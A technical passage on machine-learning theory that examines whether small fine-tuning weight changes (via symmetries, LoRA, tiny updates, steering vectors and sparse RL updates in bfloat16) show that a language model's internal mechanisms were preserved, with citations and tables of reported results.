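d/dt (‖w‖² − ‖v‖²) = −2⟨g_w, w⟩ + 2⟨g_v, v⟩ = 0

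Under gradient flow, the difference between the squared norms of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights stays constant throughout training. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the first neuron has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 3, so the difference is 1 − 9 = −8. Rescaling by 10 changes the weights to 10 and 0.3, and the difference to 99.91. Each scale gives a different value, so gradient flow can't get from the original network to any rescaled copy.

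Rotations are less tightly constrained. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) gives the conserved quantities for a product of two matrices. For an attention head's W_OW_V, these are the entries of W_OᵀW_O − W_VW_Vᵀ. A head of size 128 has 8,256 independent conserved quantities, but its weights can move in 16,384 independent directions without changing the product. The other 8,128 directions are rotations, which have no conserved quantity. The gradient is still perpendicular to them at every moment, but movements in other directions can add up to a rotation, just as a car that can't drive sideways can still shift sideways into a parking space by steering back and forth.

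Reordering neurons is a discrete change, so there is no direction for the gradient to be perpendicular to. But to swap two neurons, training would have to move each neuron's weights all the way to the other's. Halfway along a straight line, both would have the same average weights, and the network would have lost whatever distinguished them. Shuffling a whole layer of unrelated neurons would also change its matrix by about 141%, roughly nine times the largest average change in Wang's base and instruction-tuned pairs. Swapping a single pair among 11,008 neurons of equal size would change the matrix by only 1.9%, which an average could hide but a neuron-by-neuron comparison would reveal.

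### What weight decay, finite steps and Adam change

Real training doesn't follow gradient flow, so the conservation laws hold only approximately. Kunin and colleagues show that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, shrinks ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² by a factor of e^(−2λt), where λ is the strength of the decay and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The effect is small over a short run. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the value of −8 would become −7.98. Bento and Seabra explain that rotating the weights doesn't change the weight decay penalty, because the penalty depends on the sum of the squared weights, which generally changes only under a stretch.

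Finite steps also break the law. The terms proportional to η cancel, but a step of size η still changes ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² by η²(‖g_w‖² − ‖g_v‖²). Kunin and colleagues combined this effect with weight decay in a formula whose predictions matched measurements on VGG-16, an image classifier, almost perfectly over 100 passes through the training data. With larger steps, gradient descent often reaches a regime called the edge of stability, where the weights oscillate across the steepest directions of the loss. In the simplest case that Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis analyse, a model that multiplies two numbers, the oscillation brings their sizes closer together. When the oscillation stops, the remaining imbalance stops changing, usually at a nonzero value.

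Language-model developers mostly use Adam or its variant AdamW, whose steps depart further from the gradient. Adam divides each weight's step by an estimate of the recent size of that weight's gradient, so all weights take steps of similar size. For the earlier neuron with weights 1 and 3, if the loss depends only on their product, the gradient is proportional to (3, 1), which is perpendicular to the symmetry direction (1, −3). Adam's first step is along (1, 1), and about 45% of its length lies along the symmetry direction. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) found one conserved quantity under a continuous-time version of Adam for a product of two single numbers, the difference between their absolute values. It found none for larger two-layer linear networks or attention layers.

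*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) shows that Adam can also make two networks diverge when they start with the same function. For example, the weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have the product 1, but if one step lowers every weight by 0.001, the products become 0.998 and 0.990. So if a developer rescales a base model before fine-tuning it with Adam, the result will generally not be a rescaled version of the ordinary fine-tuned model. Reordering neurons is an exception. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) notes that gradient descent and Adam apply the same rule to every neuron, so training a shuffled network gives the shuffled version of the same result.

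None of this work measures how far fine-tuning moves a large language model along its symmetries. The overall weight change gives a rough limit, because it includes any such movement. A matrix that has moved by 1% of its size can't have rotated far. *HuRef* (Zeng et al., 2023), which presents a method for identifying a model's ancestor, reports that once pretraining has converged, the direction of the weight vector stays almost fixed through continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. So although Adam breaks the conservation laws, there is little sign that it moves a fine-tuned model into different coordinates.

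### When two related models use different coordinates

The objection assumes that nobody transformed the weights between the two versions. But quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, often involves such a transformation. QuaRot applies randomised rotations inside a finished model, and SpinQuant learns its rotations from a small set of sample texts. Bento and Seabra's GaugeQuant multiplies the rotation of a head's values permanently into W_V and W_O, so the change is not visible in the model's architecture.

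Bento and Seabra also describe methods that combine rotation with fine-tuning. RoSTE uses rotation with supervised fine-tuning, and RoLoRA uses it with a popular technique for training small additions to the weights. A researcher who compared such a checkpoint with its base could find almost no overlap in the rotated matrices, whether or not the mechanism had changed.

Pruning changes how neurons are numbered. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and training the result further. Zhu and colleagues traced the smaller model's 28 layers back to the larger model's 32. Each MLP block shrank from 14,336 neurons to 8,192, and in the first block the surviving neurons appear to come from throughout the original block. Neuron 5,000 in the smaller model therefore probably had a different number in the larger one. Comparing neurons by index would pair unrelated neurons even if every surviving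 weight were unchanged.

Merging combines several networks into one, usually by averaging their weights. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) treats models fine-tuned from one base separately from models with different random starts, because the latter need to be aligned before averaging makes sense. Its method for the latter aligns all the networks to a shared coordinate system that belongs to none of them. Anyone comparing the merged network with one of its sources has to apply the same alignment first.

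In distillation, a new network learns to imitate the outputs of an old one. If it starts from its own random weights, it does not inherit the old network's numbering of neurons. The same is true of separately trained models, however similar their training. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight OLMo models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They tested the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, and found no sign that neurons with the same number in the two models corresponded.

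### Weight overlap as evidence of common descent

Weight overlap therefore seems more useful for testing whether two models share an ancestor. If separately trained models have unrelated neuron numbering, matching numbering is strong evidence of shared ancestry. Zhu and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. They shuffle one model's neurons many times and check whether the original order resembles the other model more closely than the shuffled orders do. Because training treats all neurons alike, every order was equally likely if the models are independent. The proportion of shuffles that match at least as well as the original therefore gives an exact p-value, the probability of so close a match by chance.

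A faster version pairs the neurons of one model with those of the other to maximize total cosine similarity. It then computes the rank correlation between the paired neurons' numbers and combines the results from all layers. The team ran the tests on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 shared an ancestor, and the tests identified all of them. The table gives some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B, along with the logarithm of a measure of how much the models' next-token predictions differ, where a more negative number means more similar predictions.

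| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Relation | Output difference (log) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Independent | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | Independent | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | Independent | −8.38 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Descendant | −10.87 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama 7B | Descendant | −10.62 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Descendant | −10.24 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llama 2's predictions are closer to those of the first Llama, an independent model, than to those of any of the three Llama 2 descendants compared here. Weights are much better evidence of descent than of similar behaviour.

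This test fails if someone shuffles the neurons after fine-tuning, for instance to hide a model's origin. Zhu and colleagues' second test runs text through both models, pairs the neurons of each gated MLP block first by their gate values and then by their W_up values, and measures whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling affects both pairings equally, so it can't hide a relationship. The output isn't guaranteed to be a true p-value, but across the 141 independent model pairs it was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as a p-value should be. For every related model pair, it was practically zero.

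HuRef multiplies weight matrices together and compares the products, which symmetries leave unchanged. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), HuRef turns these products into an image that people can compare by eye, with a cryptographic proof that the image is genuine. *SELF* (2025) builds its fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues. In one trial, reordering the whole network greatly changed the query and key weights but barely affected the fingerprint or the model's output.

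Reports differ on how well the HuRef approach withstands permutation of the weights. *REEF* (2024) found that the similarity of the invariant products fell almost to zero. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested four kinds of permutation on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that the similarity stayed stable, while direct weight comparison deteriorated. The later result is more plausible algebraically, provided the permutations preserve the network's function. *REEF* describes permuting the columns of weight matrices, which would explain the drop if no matching changes were made elsewhere. Even if the products withstand function-preserving permutations, Zhu and colleagues found output-preserving transformations that they don't withstand.

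### Why descent does not settle whether a mechanism survived

A lineage test is useful because further training doesn't change its result. For the same reason, it is a poor test of whether a mechanism survived, since the result of a survival test has to change when training alters the mechanism. Llemma, a mathematics model, was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, or 37.5% of Llama 2's own training, and its p-value is as small as that of Vicuna, a chat model. Such small p-values are weak evidence that the neurons match closely, because with 11,008 neurons, a rank correlation of only 0.3 in a single layer would give a p-value below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

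Independent models can still share a mechanism. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, so a network distilled from a random start counts as independent of its teacher no matter how closely it copies the teacher's method. The separately trained Pythia models in Trott's experiment would also count as independent, although they developed the same kind of attention head at about the same stage of training.

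Zhu and colleagues replaced Vicuna's MLP blocks, one at a time, with randomly initialized blocks twice as wide, and trained each new block to reproduce the old block's outputs. The second test still linked every replacement to Llama 2, even though the new blocks had inherited none of Llama 2's weights. The test apparently responds to what the neurons compute as well as to where their weights came from. This makes it more relevant to mechanisms than a plain comparison of weights, but it indicates only whether two models are related and doesn't identify which computations changed.

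For the parameter criterion, symmetries matter mainly when overlap is low. Rotating, pruning, merging or retraining a network can remove the overlap and leave the mechanism in place, so a researcher has to know whether any of these happened before concluding that the mechanism is gone. When overlap is high, the two models already share coordinates, so there is no symmetry to undo, but the small difference between their weights may still change what they compute.

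## How a low-rank update can change what a network computes

Low-rank updates make it easiest to work out how a small weight change alters a computation, because the algebra shows exactly which inputs they affect. They are also common, since training them takes far less memory than training a whole model.

### How low-rank adaptation works

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained matrix W and trains only a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, write the new matrix as

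W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W is an m × n matrix, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is usually far smaller than m or n. The constant α/r scales the update, and the rest of this section treats it as part of B. The update multiplies each column of B by the dot product of the input and the matching row of A, then adds the results to the output. Training starts with B at zero and A at random values, so the model initially computes what it did before.

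For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1 trains 8,192. Developers can later add BA to W and discard B and A. The merged matrix usually differs from W in every entry, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found sparse updates after reinforcement learning.

The factors have a symmetry of their own. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

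This is the same freedom that an attention head has in its values and outputs. At rank 16, it gives each adapter 256 free dimensions. At rank 1, G is a single non-zero number, and choosing −1 flips the sign of every entry in both factors. The cosine between the old and new versions of each factor is then −1, although the update to W is identical. Comparing two adapters' factors entry by entry can therefore produce a false mismatch, even when both adapters belong to the same base model. Comparing the products BA instead avoids this.

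### A 1.6% weight change that transforms one output

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and columns, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/4096. The squares of its 4096² entries add up to about 4,096, so its Frobenius norm is about 64. Now add a rank-one update

ΔW = uvᵀ

where u and v are vectors of length 1. This update stretches v by a factor of 1 and sends everything perpendicular to v to zero, so its spectral norm and its Frobenius norm are both 1.

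The relative weight change is 1/64, or 1.6%. The update is almost perpendicular to W when we flatten both into lists, so the cosine between the old and new matrices is about

1 / √(1 + 1/4096) ≈ 0.9999

By either measure the matrix has hardly changed, but its output for the input v changes substantially. Each entry of Wv is a random number with variance 1/4096, and there are 4,096 of them, so Wv has length close to 1. The update adds u(vᵀv) = u, which also has length 1, so the change is about as large as the original output. Since u is unrelated to Wv, the new output points about 45 degrees away from the old one.

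For any other input x, the update adds (vᵀx)u, whose length depends on how much of x lies along v. An input of length 1 in a random direction typically has a component of about 1/64 along v, so its output changes by about 1.6%. This matches the relative weight change because, for any update, the average of ‖ΔWx‖² over all inputs x of length 1 equals the squared Frobenius norm ‖ΔW‖² divided by 4096. Relative weight change therefore measures the typical change in the output if every input direction is equally likely, while the spectral norm measures the largest change that any input direction can produce.

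How much an update of a given size changes the output depends on how it is spread over input directions. If we divide a Frobenius norm of 1 evenly among 16 input directions, the output changes by up to 25%. If we divide it among all 4,096, the output changes by 1.6% for every input. An even spread isn't necessarily safer, since Altaf's random numbers disturbed practically every input in every layer and ruined the model.

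The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- W stretches all directions about equally on average. Trained matrices don't. If Wv had length 10, the same update would change the output by only 10%, and if Wv had length 0.1, the change would be ten times the original output.
- The layer receives inputs with a substantial component along v. If none of them has one, the update does nothing.
- Later layers respond to u. If they ignore that direction, the layer's output changes but the network's does not.

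The second assumption is often reasonable for the data used in fine-tuning. The gradient for W from one token is the product of an error signal and that token's input vector, so training builds its updates from inputs the layer received. But the size of the update doesn't show whether the directions of those inputs also appear in the inputs to an older mechanism.

### Which inputs a low-rank update leaves alone

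Low rank does come with one exact guarantee. If Ax = 0, then

(W + BA)x = Wx

The update BA doesn't change the matrix's output for any input perpendicular to every row of A. At rank 16, these inputs form a 4,080-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional input space. For an input x that is nearly perpendicular to the rows, the output changes by at most the spectral norm of B times the length of Ax. A researcher who knows which inputs a mechanism uses can run the model on them, measure Ax and calculate the most that the update could have changed the matrix's output for each one.

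This guarantee covers less than the dimension count suggests. Real inputs don't spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, and if they all share a component along v, a rank-one update will shift every output. The guarantee also applies to only one matrix at a time. Suppose an update in layer 5 writes a new direction into the residual stream, and the update in layer 20 acts on that direction. The layer 20 update then affects an input even if that input's activations in the base model would not have triggered it. To conclude that a mechanism is untouched, one would need Ax to be zero at every updated matrix in its path, for the inputs those matrices receive in the fine-tuned model.

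Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues made deliberate use of this selectivity in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their method, ROME, rewrites one fact in a language model, for instance so that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, by a rank-one change to a single matrix. It treats the second matrix of an MLP block as a memory that turns a vector k, representing the subject, into a vector holding facts about it. To make the matrix return a new vector t instead, ROME sets

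W′ = W + (t − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C describes how the block's hidden vectors vary over ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly t. The factor C⁻¹ turns the update's input direction away from directions that are common in ordinary text, which keeps the average disturbance to other subjects as small as possible.

An edit like this can reverse the model's answer to a question without changing the steps that produce it. The model still forms a vector for the subject, uses it to look up stored content and passes the result on, but the content is now different. So a large change in behaviour on some inputs doesn't by itself mean that a mechanism has gone.

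### New singular directions

Each singular value of a matrix has an input direction and an output direction, called its singular vectors. A strong enough low-rank update can add a new dominant direction. The singular values of the random matrix above run from near 0 to about 2. By a standard result in random matrix theory, a rank-one update of spectral norm θ produces a separate largest singular value of about θ + 1/θ once θ exceeds 1. An update with norm 3 is only 4.7% of the size of W, but it accounts for almost all of the new matrix's strongest stretch, which is by a factor of about 3.3.

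Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for such directions in real models. They define an intruder dimension as a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. Such a vector can exist even though the original singular vectors span the whole space, because a vector that combines all 4,096 of them equally has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

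The researchers examined the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix in several fine-tuned models. In LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics or code, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning almost never did. At rank 2,048, the LoRA model trained on mathematics had none and resembled a fully fine-tuned model. The choice of α also mattered. When the researchers fixed it at 8 instead of raising it with the rank, intruder dimensions appeared at every rank.

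Intruder dimensions affect what the model retains. When the team fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller model, at several learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with loss on text like its pretraining data. For LLaMA2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was 0.59. To test for causation, the team shrank only the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained with LoRA on mathematics at rank 256, cutting those dimensions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar strength increased forgetting.

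This is good evidence that a few directions can interfere with older capabilities, but it doesn't mean that LoRA is generally more destructive than full fine-tuning. After training on a single task, the LoRA models usually forgot less than the fully fine-tuned ones. The LoRA models forgot more when the team trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged each adapter into the weights before the next task, because intruder dimensions accumulated.

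*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, which found that LoRA can match the performance of full fine-tuning even at rank 1. This is consistent with the work of Shuttleworth and colleagues, whose RoBERTa models also reached equal accuracy on the fine-tuning task. They claim that models with equal scores can differ in structure and in how they handle anything outside that task.

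Counting intruder dimensions needs no test inputs, and the team suggests it as a way to choose between two models that score equally well. But finding none would not show that a mechanism survived. In the random-matrix example, an update of norm 0.5 is too small to produce a separate singular value, but it still changes the output for v by half.

### Training 13 numbers

Morris and colleagues asked how small an update can be and still improve a model's mathematics. Even at rank 1, LoRA trains millions of numbers in a model with billions of weights. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the two strongest singular directions of each matrix and trains only how to recombine them:

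W′ = W + UΣ(c₁P₁ + … + c₁₃P₁₃)Vᵀ

U and V hold the singular vectors, Σ holds the singular values, and each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training adjusts only the coefficients c, which all the matrices in the network can share. The count of 13 refers to these coefficients, but far more weights change because the update applies to seven matrices in every block.

The main test model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, although the abstract calls it the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5. It had already been post-trained, so the result applies to a further round of training, not the step from a base model to an assistant. The team trained it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and rewarded each exactly correct final answer. They tried seven learning rates and kept the best one for each update size, averaging over three random seeds.

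With 13 coefficients, accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, and with 120 it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of coefficients. Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much information the model has to absorb under each method. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per sampled answer. A worked answer contains many words that don't matter for solving the problem, and in supervised fine-tuning the model has to fit them all.

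The starting score of 76% is doubtful. For their experiments on harder problems, Morris and colleagues list the same model, before this training, at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure they took from another team. They give 76.0% as the score of the smaller 3-billion-weight model. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) independently trained models with TinyLoRA on competition-style mathematics. They tested the models both by sampling each token according to the model's probabilities and by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The table gives GSM8K scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all with reinforcement learning.

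| Experiment | Trained coefficients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, trained on GSM8K | 13 | 76% | 91% |
| Morris and colleagues, trained on harder problems | 13 | 88.2% | 91.8% |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, sampling | 16 | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, greedy decoding | 16 | 91.7% | 91.6% |

The two teams' final scores agree closely, but their starting scores differ. The same pattern appears on MATH-500, a harder set of problems. In the first team's experiments, training 13 coefficients raised the model's score from 64.6% to 74.6%, but the second team measured 75.4% for the model without this training, using greedy decoding. Prompts, answer checking and length limits can change such scores, so some of the reported gain may come from adapting the model to a particular test format. The second team used different training data, so its runs are not an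 exact replication, but the jump from 76% to 91% is still weak evidence that the model learned any mathematics from training 13 coefficients.

Tiny updates had clearer effects on models with more room to improve. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 256 coefficients on the Qwen2.5-7B base model, which raised its sampled accuracy on GSM8K from 64.9% to 80.5% but its greedy accuracy only from 88.0% to 88.2%. On MATH-500, the sampled score rose by 16.9 points and the greedy score by 3.1. So training mostly made the model more likely to produce answers that were already its first choice. Three models from other families, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, gained at most 1.9 points with four or fewer coefficients.

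### Switching on a mechanism or building one

Morris and colleagues theorize that so few numbers could be enough because the model may already have the knowledge the task needs. It would then only have to change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. They also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. On this reading, the tiny update switches on an existing mechanism. Alternatively, the update might create a new mechanism by connecting existing components that had never worked together.

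A small network shows why counting parameters can't decide between the two:

ReLU(x) + c·ReLU(x − 1)

With c = 0, the network returns every positive number unchanged. With c = −1, it becomes the one-layer capping network from the discussion of symmetries, so an input of 3 gives 1 instead of 3. This change could be described as switching on a cap, because the second neuron was already computing the excess over 1, or as building one, because the original network never capped anything and didn't use the excess. Only one weight changes under either description, but the descriptions differ on whether the steps were already connected before the change.

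The update's thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, which limits how much it can record about its training data. It can't hold a copy of the training problems, for example. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA because a short enough description of the update allows a mathematical guarantee about performance on new problems. But 26 bytes are enough to describe the update only to someone who already has the 7.6 billion weights and the random matrices, so the size of the update doesn't show how much it changes the network's computation.

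Several studies nevertheless treat a small update as evidence that the mechanism already existed in the base model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning selects among capabilities the model already has rather than teaching new ones. As partial evidence, it reports that a rank-32 adapter trained on only 100 problems matched the accuracy of reinforcement-learned models on GSM8K and MATH-500, using 0.27% to 0.49% of the base model's parameters. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) found that a rank-one adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning gains from full fine-tuning. Because the adapter computes a single number per token for each adapted matrix, researchers could examine what activated it, and they found these activations about as interpretable as those of ordinary neurons. Both results show that a small update can produce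 most of the gains, but the size of the update doesn't show that the base model was already carrying out the same steps.

The best argument for the switching view comes from updates even simpler than LoRA. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the residual stream. It is the same for every token and input, so the frozen weights must do any calculation that depends on the problem. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained one vector per layer to imitate a model trained with reinforcement learning, and recovered over 85% of that model's gain on most tasks. The method worked much less well near the output, and when the imitated model had not come from reinforcement learning.

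Even this is inconclusive, because a steering vector can put the network into states that it never reached on its own, where the components supplied by the frozen weights may interact in new ways. Researchers need evidence about the steps, and in one case they have it.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train a single vector at a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vector in the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. No later layer can process this vector, so it can only raise or lower the probabilities of particular tokens. Its main effect was to make the model start its answer with "To". Giving the unmodified base model the same opening word raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Most of the vector's benefit therefore came from improving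 how the answer began, after which the base model's own computation produced the rest of the answer.

The team trained a vector in the second-to-last layer in the same way, with the same number of parameters and for the same reward, but it worked differently. More than half of its gain remained when it skipped the final block's attention and entered the block's MLP directly. Besides promoting "To", it favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", along with line breaks and Python comment markers, which often come before a block of mathematics. The two vectors thus improved the same model's accuracy by partly different mechanisms.

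The direction of an update can be as poor a guide as its size to how the update changes what a network computes. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn on a science task, forcing each set to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones at every layer. The first reached 67.5% accuracy by itself and the eighth reached 62.0%. All eight sets support the same behaviour, but the experiment doesn't establish whether they do so by the same steps. Sinii and colleagues, however, found that perpendicular replacements for single vectors in two middle layers did not match the originals. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and only Cai and colleagues intervened at many layers at once.

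Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models, which tests whether a direction still works after further training. Vectors trained on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain from vectors trained on that version itself. The figure was 55% for the 7-billion-weight pair and 74% for Llama 3.1-8B. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the 7-billion-weight instruction-tuned model worse, although both models were trained from the same base.

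## Why few or small weight changes do not show that a mechanism was kept

Researchers call an update small if it has low rank and acts on few input directions, if it changes few weights, or if it changes each weight only slightly. An update can have any one of these properties without the others, and none of them limits how much the network's computation can change.

### Count, size and rank

The table compares four updates to the random matrix from the previous section, which has 4,096 rows and columns and a Frobenius norm of 64. Each update has Frobenius norm 1, so the relative weight change is 1.6%. The last column gives the largest change each update can make to the output for an input of length 1. The original output for such an input typically has length 1.

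| Update | Entries changed | Rank | Largest output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single entry changes by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each diagonal entry changes by 1/64 | 4,096 (0.02%) | 4,096 | 0.016 |
| A rank-one pattern over the whole matrix | 16.8 million (100%) | 1 | 1 |
| Random numbers over the whole matrix | 16.8 million (100%) | 4,096 | 0.03 |

Changing one weight can have as large an effect as changing all 16.8 million in a rank-one pattern. A merged rank-one LoRA update belongs in the third row. Updates from reinforcement learning (RL) without LoRA are closer to the second row, since they leave most entries unchanged but have nearly full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found average update ranks between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum in four models, each trained with a different algorithm.

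A weight update can have nearly full rank even when a few strong directions produce most of its effect, because the many weak directions also count toward the rank. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) isolates the strongest singular direction of each RL update, rescales it to the size of the whole update, and argues that this rank-one part accounts for most of the gain in reasoning.

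### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

The claim that RL changes few weights comes mainly from Mukherjee and colleagues, who compared ten pairs of public models covering seven algorithms. One, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to more than 8,000 steps of RL, and 86% of its weights stayed the same. The changes were spread over almost all layers and matrices, except the normalisation layers, which had hardly any.

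The number of weights that change seems to depend more on the training data than on the use of rewards. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct answers that the model had generated itself left 91% of the weights unchanged. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left only about 7% unchanged when those answers were unlike the model's own. Removing the penalty that keeps a model's predictions close to their starting point made almost no difference to how many weights changed.

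The team also tested whether training only the changed weights is sufficient. They recorded which weights differed at the end of a run, then repeated the training from the same starting model with all other weights frozen. The restricted run scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the original. With DPO, the restricted run averaged 41.9% over five tests and the original averaged 40.3%. As mentioned earlier, the restricted and original versions agree completely at a tolerance of 0.0001, but this is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how well the starting model would agree with either version at that tolerance.

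If training only the changed weights matches the full run's results, that is good evidence that changing those weights is enough to learn what the full run learned. It does not show whether the frozen weights still take part in the same computation. In the small network ReLU(x) + c·ReLU(x − 1), training might change only c, from 0 to −1. Repeating the run with every other weight frozen would reproduce the result exactly, yet the network would have gone from passing positive inputs through unchanged to capping them at 1.

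Some researchers use "sparse" to describe changes in a model's outputs rather than its weights. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba let a base model write its answers but replaced about 10% of the tokens with choices from the RL-trained version, which was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. This result is compatible with any number of changed weights, because it only concerns how many tokens had to be replaced.

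### How bfloat16 hides small changes

The number format with eight binary digits that most of these models use is called bfloat16. Between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2ᵉ⁻⁷ apart. Rounding to the nearest number erases any update smaller than half that gap. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, calculate that half a gap is between 0.195% and 0.391% of the weight's size. (This is a different team from the one that tested models for common ancestry.)

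For a weight near 0.02, the gap between neighboring stored values is about 0.00012, so the weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. RL runs often use a learning rate of 0.000001, and Adam moves each weight by roughly that much per step. The weight would therefore need about 60 steps in the same direction to change its stored value.

Training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, where these small steps accumulate, and rounds it to bfloat16 to run the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured the effect in five models. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same.

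This casts doubt on Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion that training left about 70% of the weights in one run untouched. They compared bfloat16 checkpoints, which can't reveal changes smaller than the threshold. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Both their paper and Miahi and Belilovsky's cite a 2025 study by Shenfeld and others in which 32-bit training removed most or all of the sparsity.

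Rounding may also explain why the normalisation layers seem to stay fixed. Their gains are often near 1, where a change must reach 0.002 to 0.004 before it alters the stored value. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a change that large takes thousands of steps in one direction.

The number of weights that change also depends on the optimiser. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent changed far fewer weights during RL than AdamW did, with competitive performance. The suggested reason is that AdamW enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, so more of those steps exceed the rounding threshold. Two runs can therefore produce similarly capable models and still differ greatly in how many weights they change.

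Rounding can turn a dense, low-rank update into a sparse one of full rank. Suppose training adds 0.003 to every entry of the matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). This update has rank 1. In bfloat16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so 1.003 rounds back to 1. The next number above 0.5 is about 0.5039, so 0.503 rounds up to 0.5039. The stored update has rows (0, 0.0039) and (0.0039, 0), so half the entries are unchanged and the rank is 2.

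### The same model under two definitions of "unchanged"

Zhu and colleagues object to the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues mostly used, because it ignores the size of the weight. A weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues count a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is identical before and after training. By this rule, 36% to 92% of the weights stayed the same through RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% through supervised fine-tuning.

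*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the fixed tolerance to two of the same models, DeepCoder and DeepScaleR, so the results can be compared directly. For the other three models in the table, Mukherjee and colleagues give results at several tolerances. Under the strict rule for these models, a weight counts as unchanged if it differs by at most 0.00000001.

| RL-trained model | Unchanged, strict rule | Unchanged, tolerance of 0.00001 |
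|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder 1.5B | 45.5% | 70.3% |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 53.8% | 77.4% |
| Eurus 7B KTO | 71.8% | 96.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 52.5% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | 68.1% | 68.5% |

The looser rule adds more than 20 percentage points for four of the five models and almost nothing for the fifth. The difference between supervised and RL training is also less consistent than the averages suggest. Wu and colleagues list a supervised model with 60% of its weights unchanged and an RL model with 47%, both measured with the fixed tolerance.

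### Which weights change, and in which coordinates

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern of RL updates by three combined effects. First, this kind of RL learns from answers the model produces itself, and each step keeps the new predictions close to the old ones, which limits the size of the update. Second, the structure of the pretrained weights steers the update away from the strongest singular directions. Third, bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, so weights that receive only weak updates appear unchanged.

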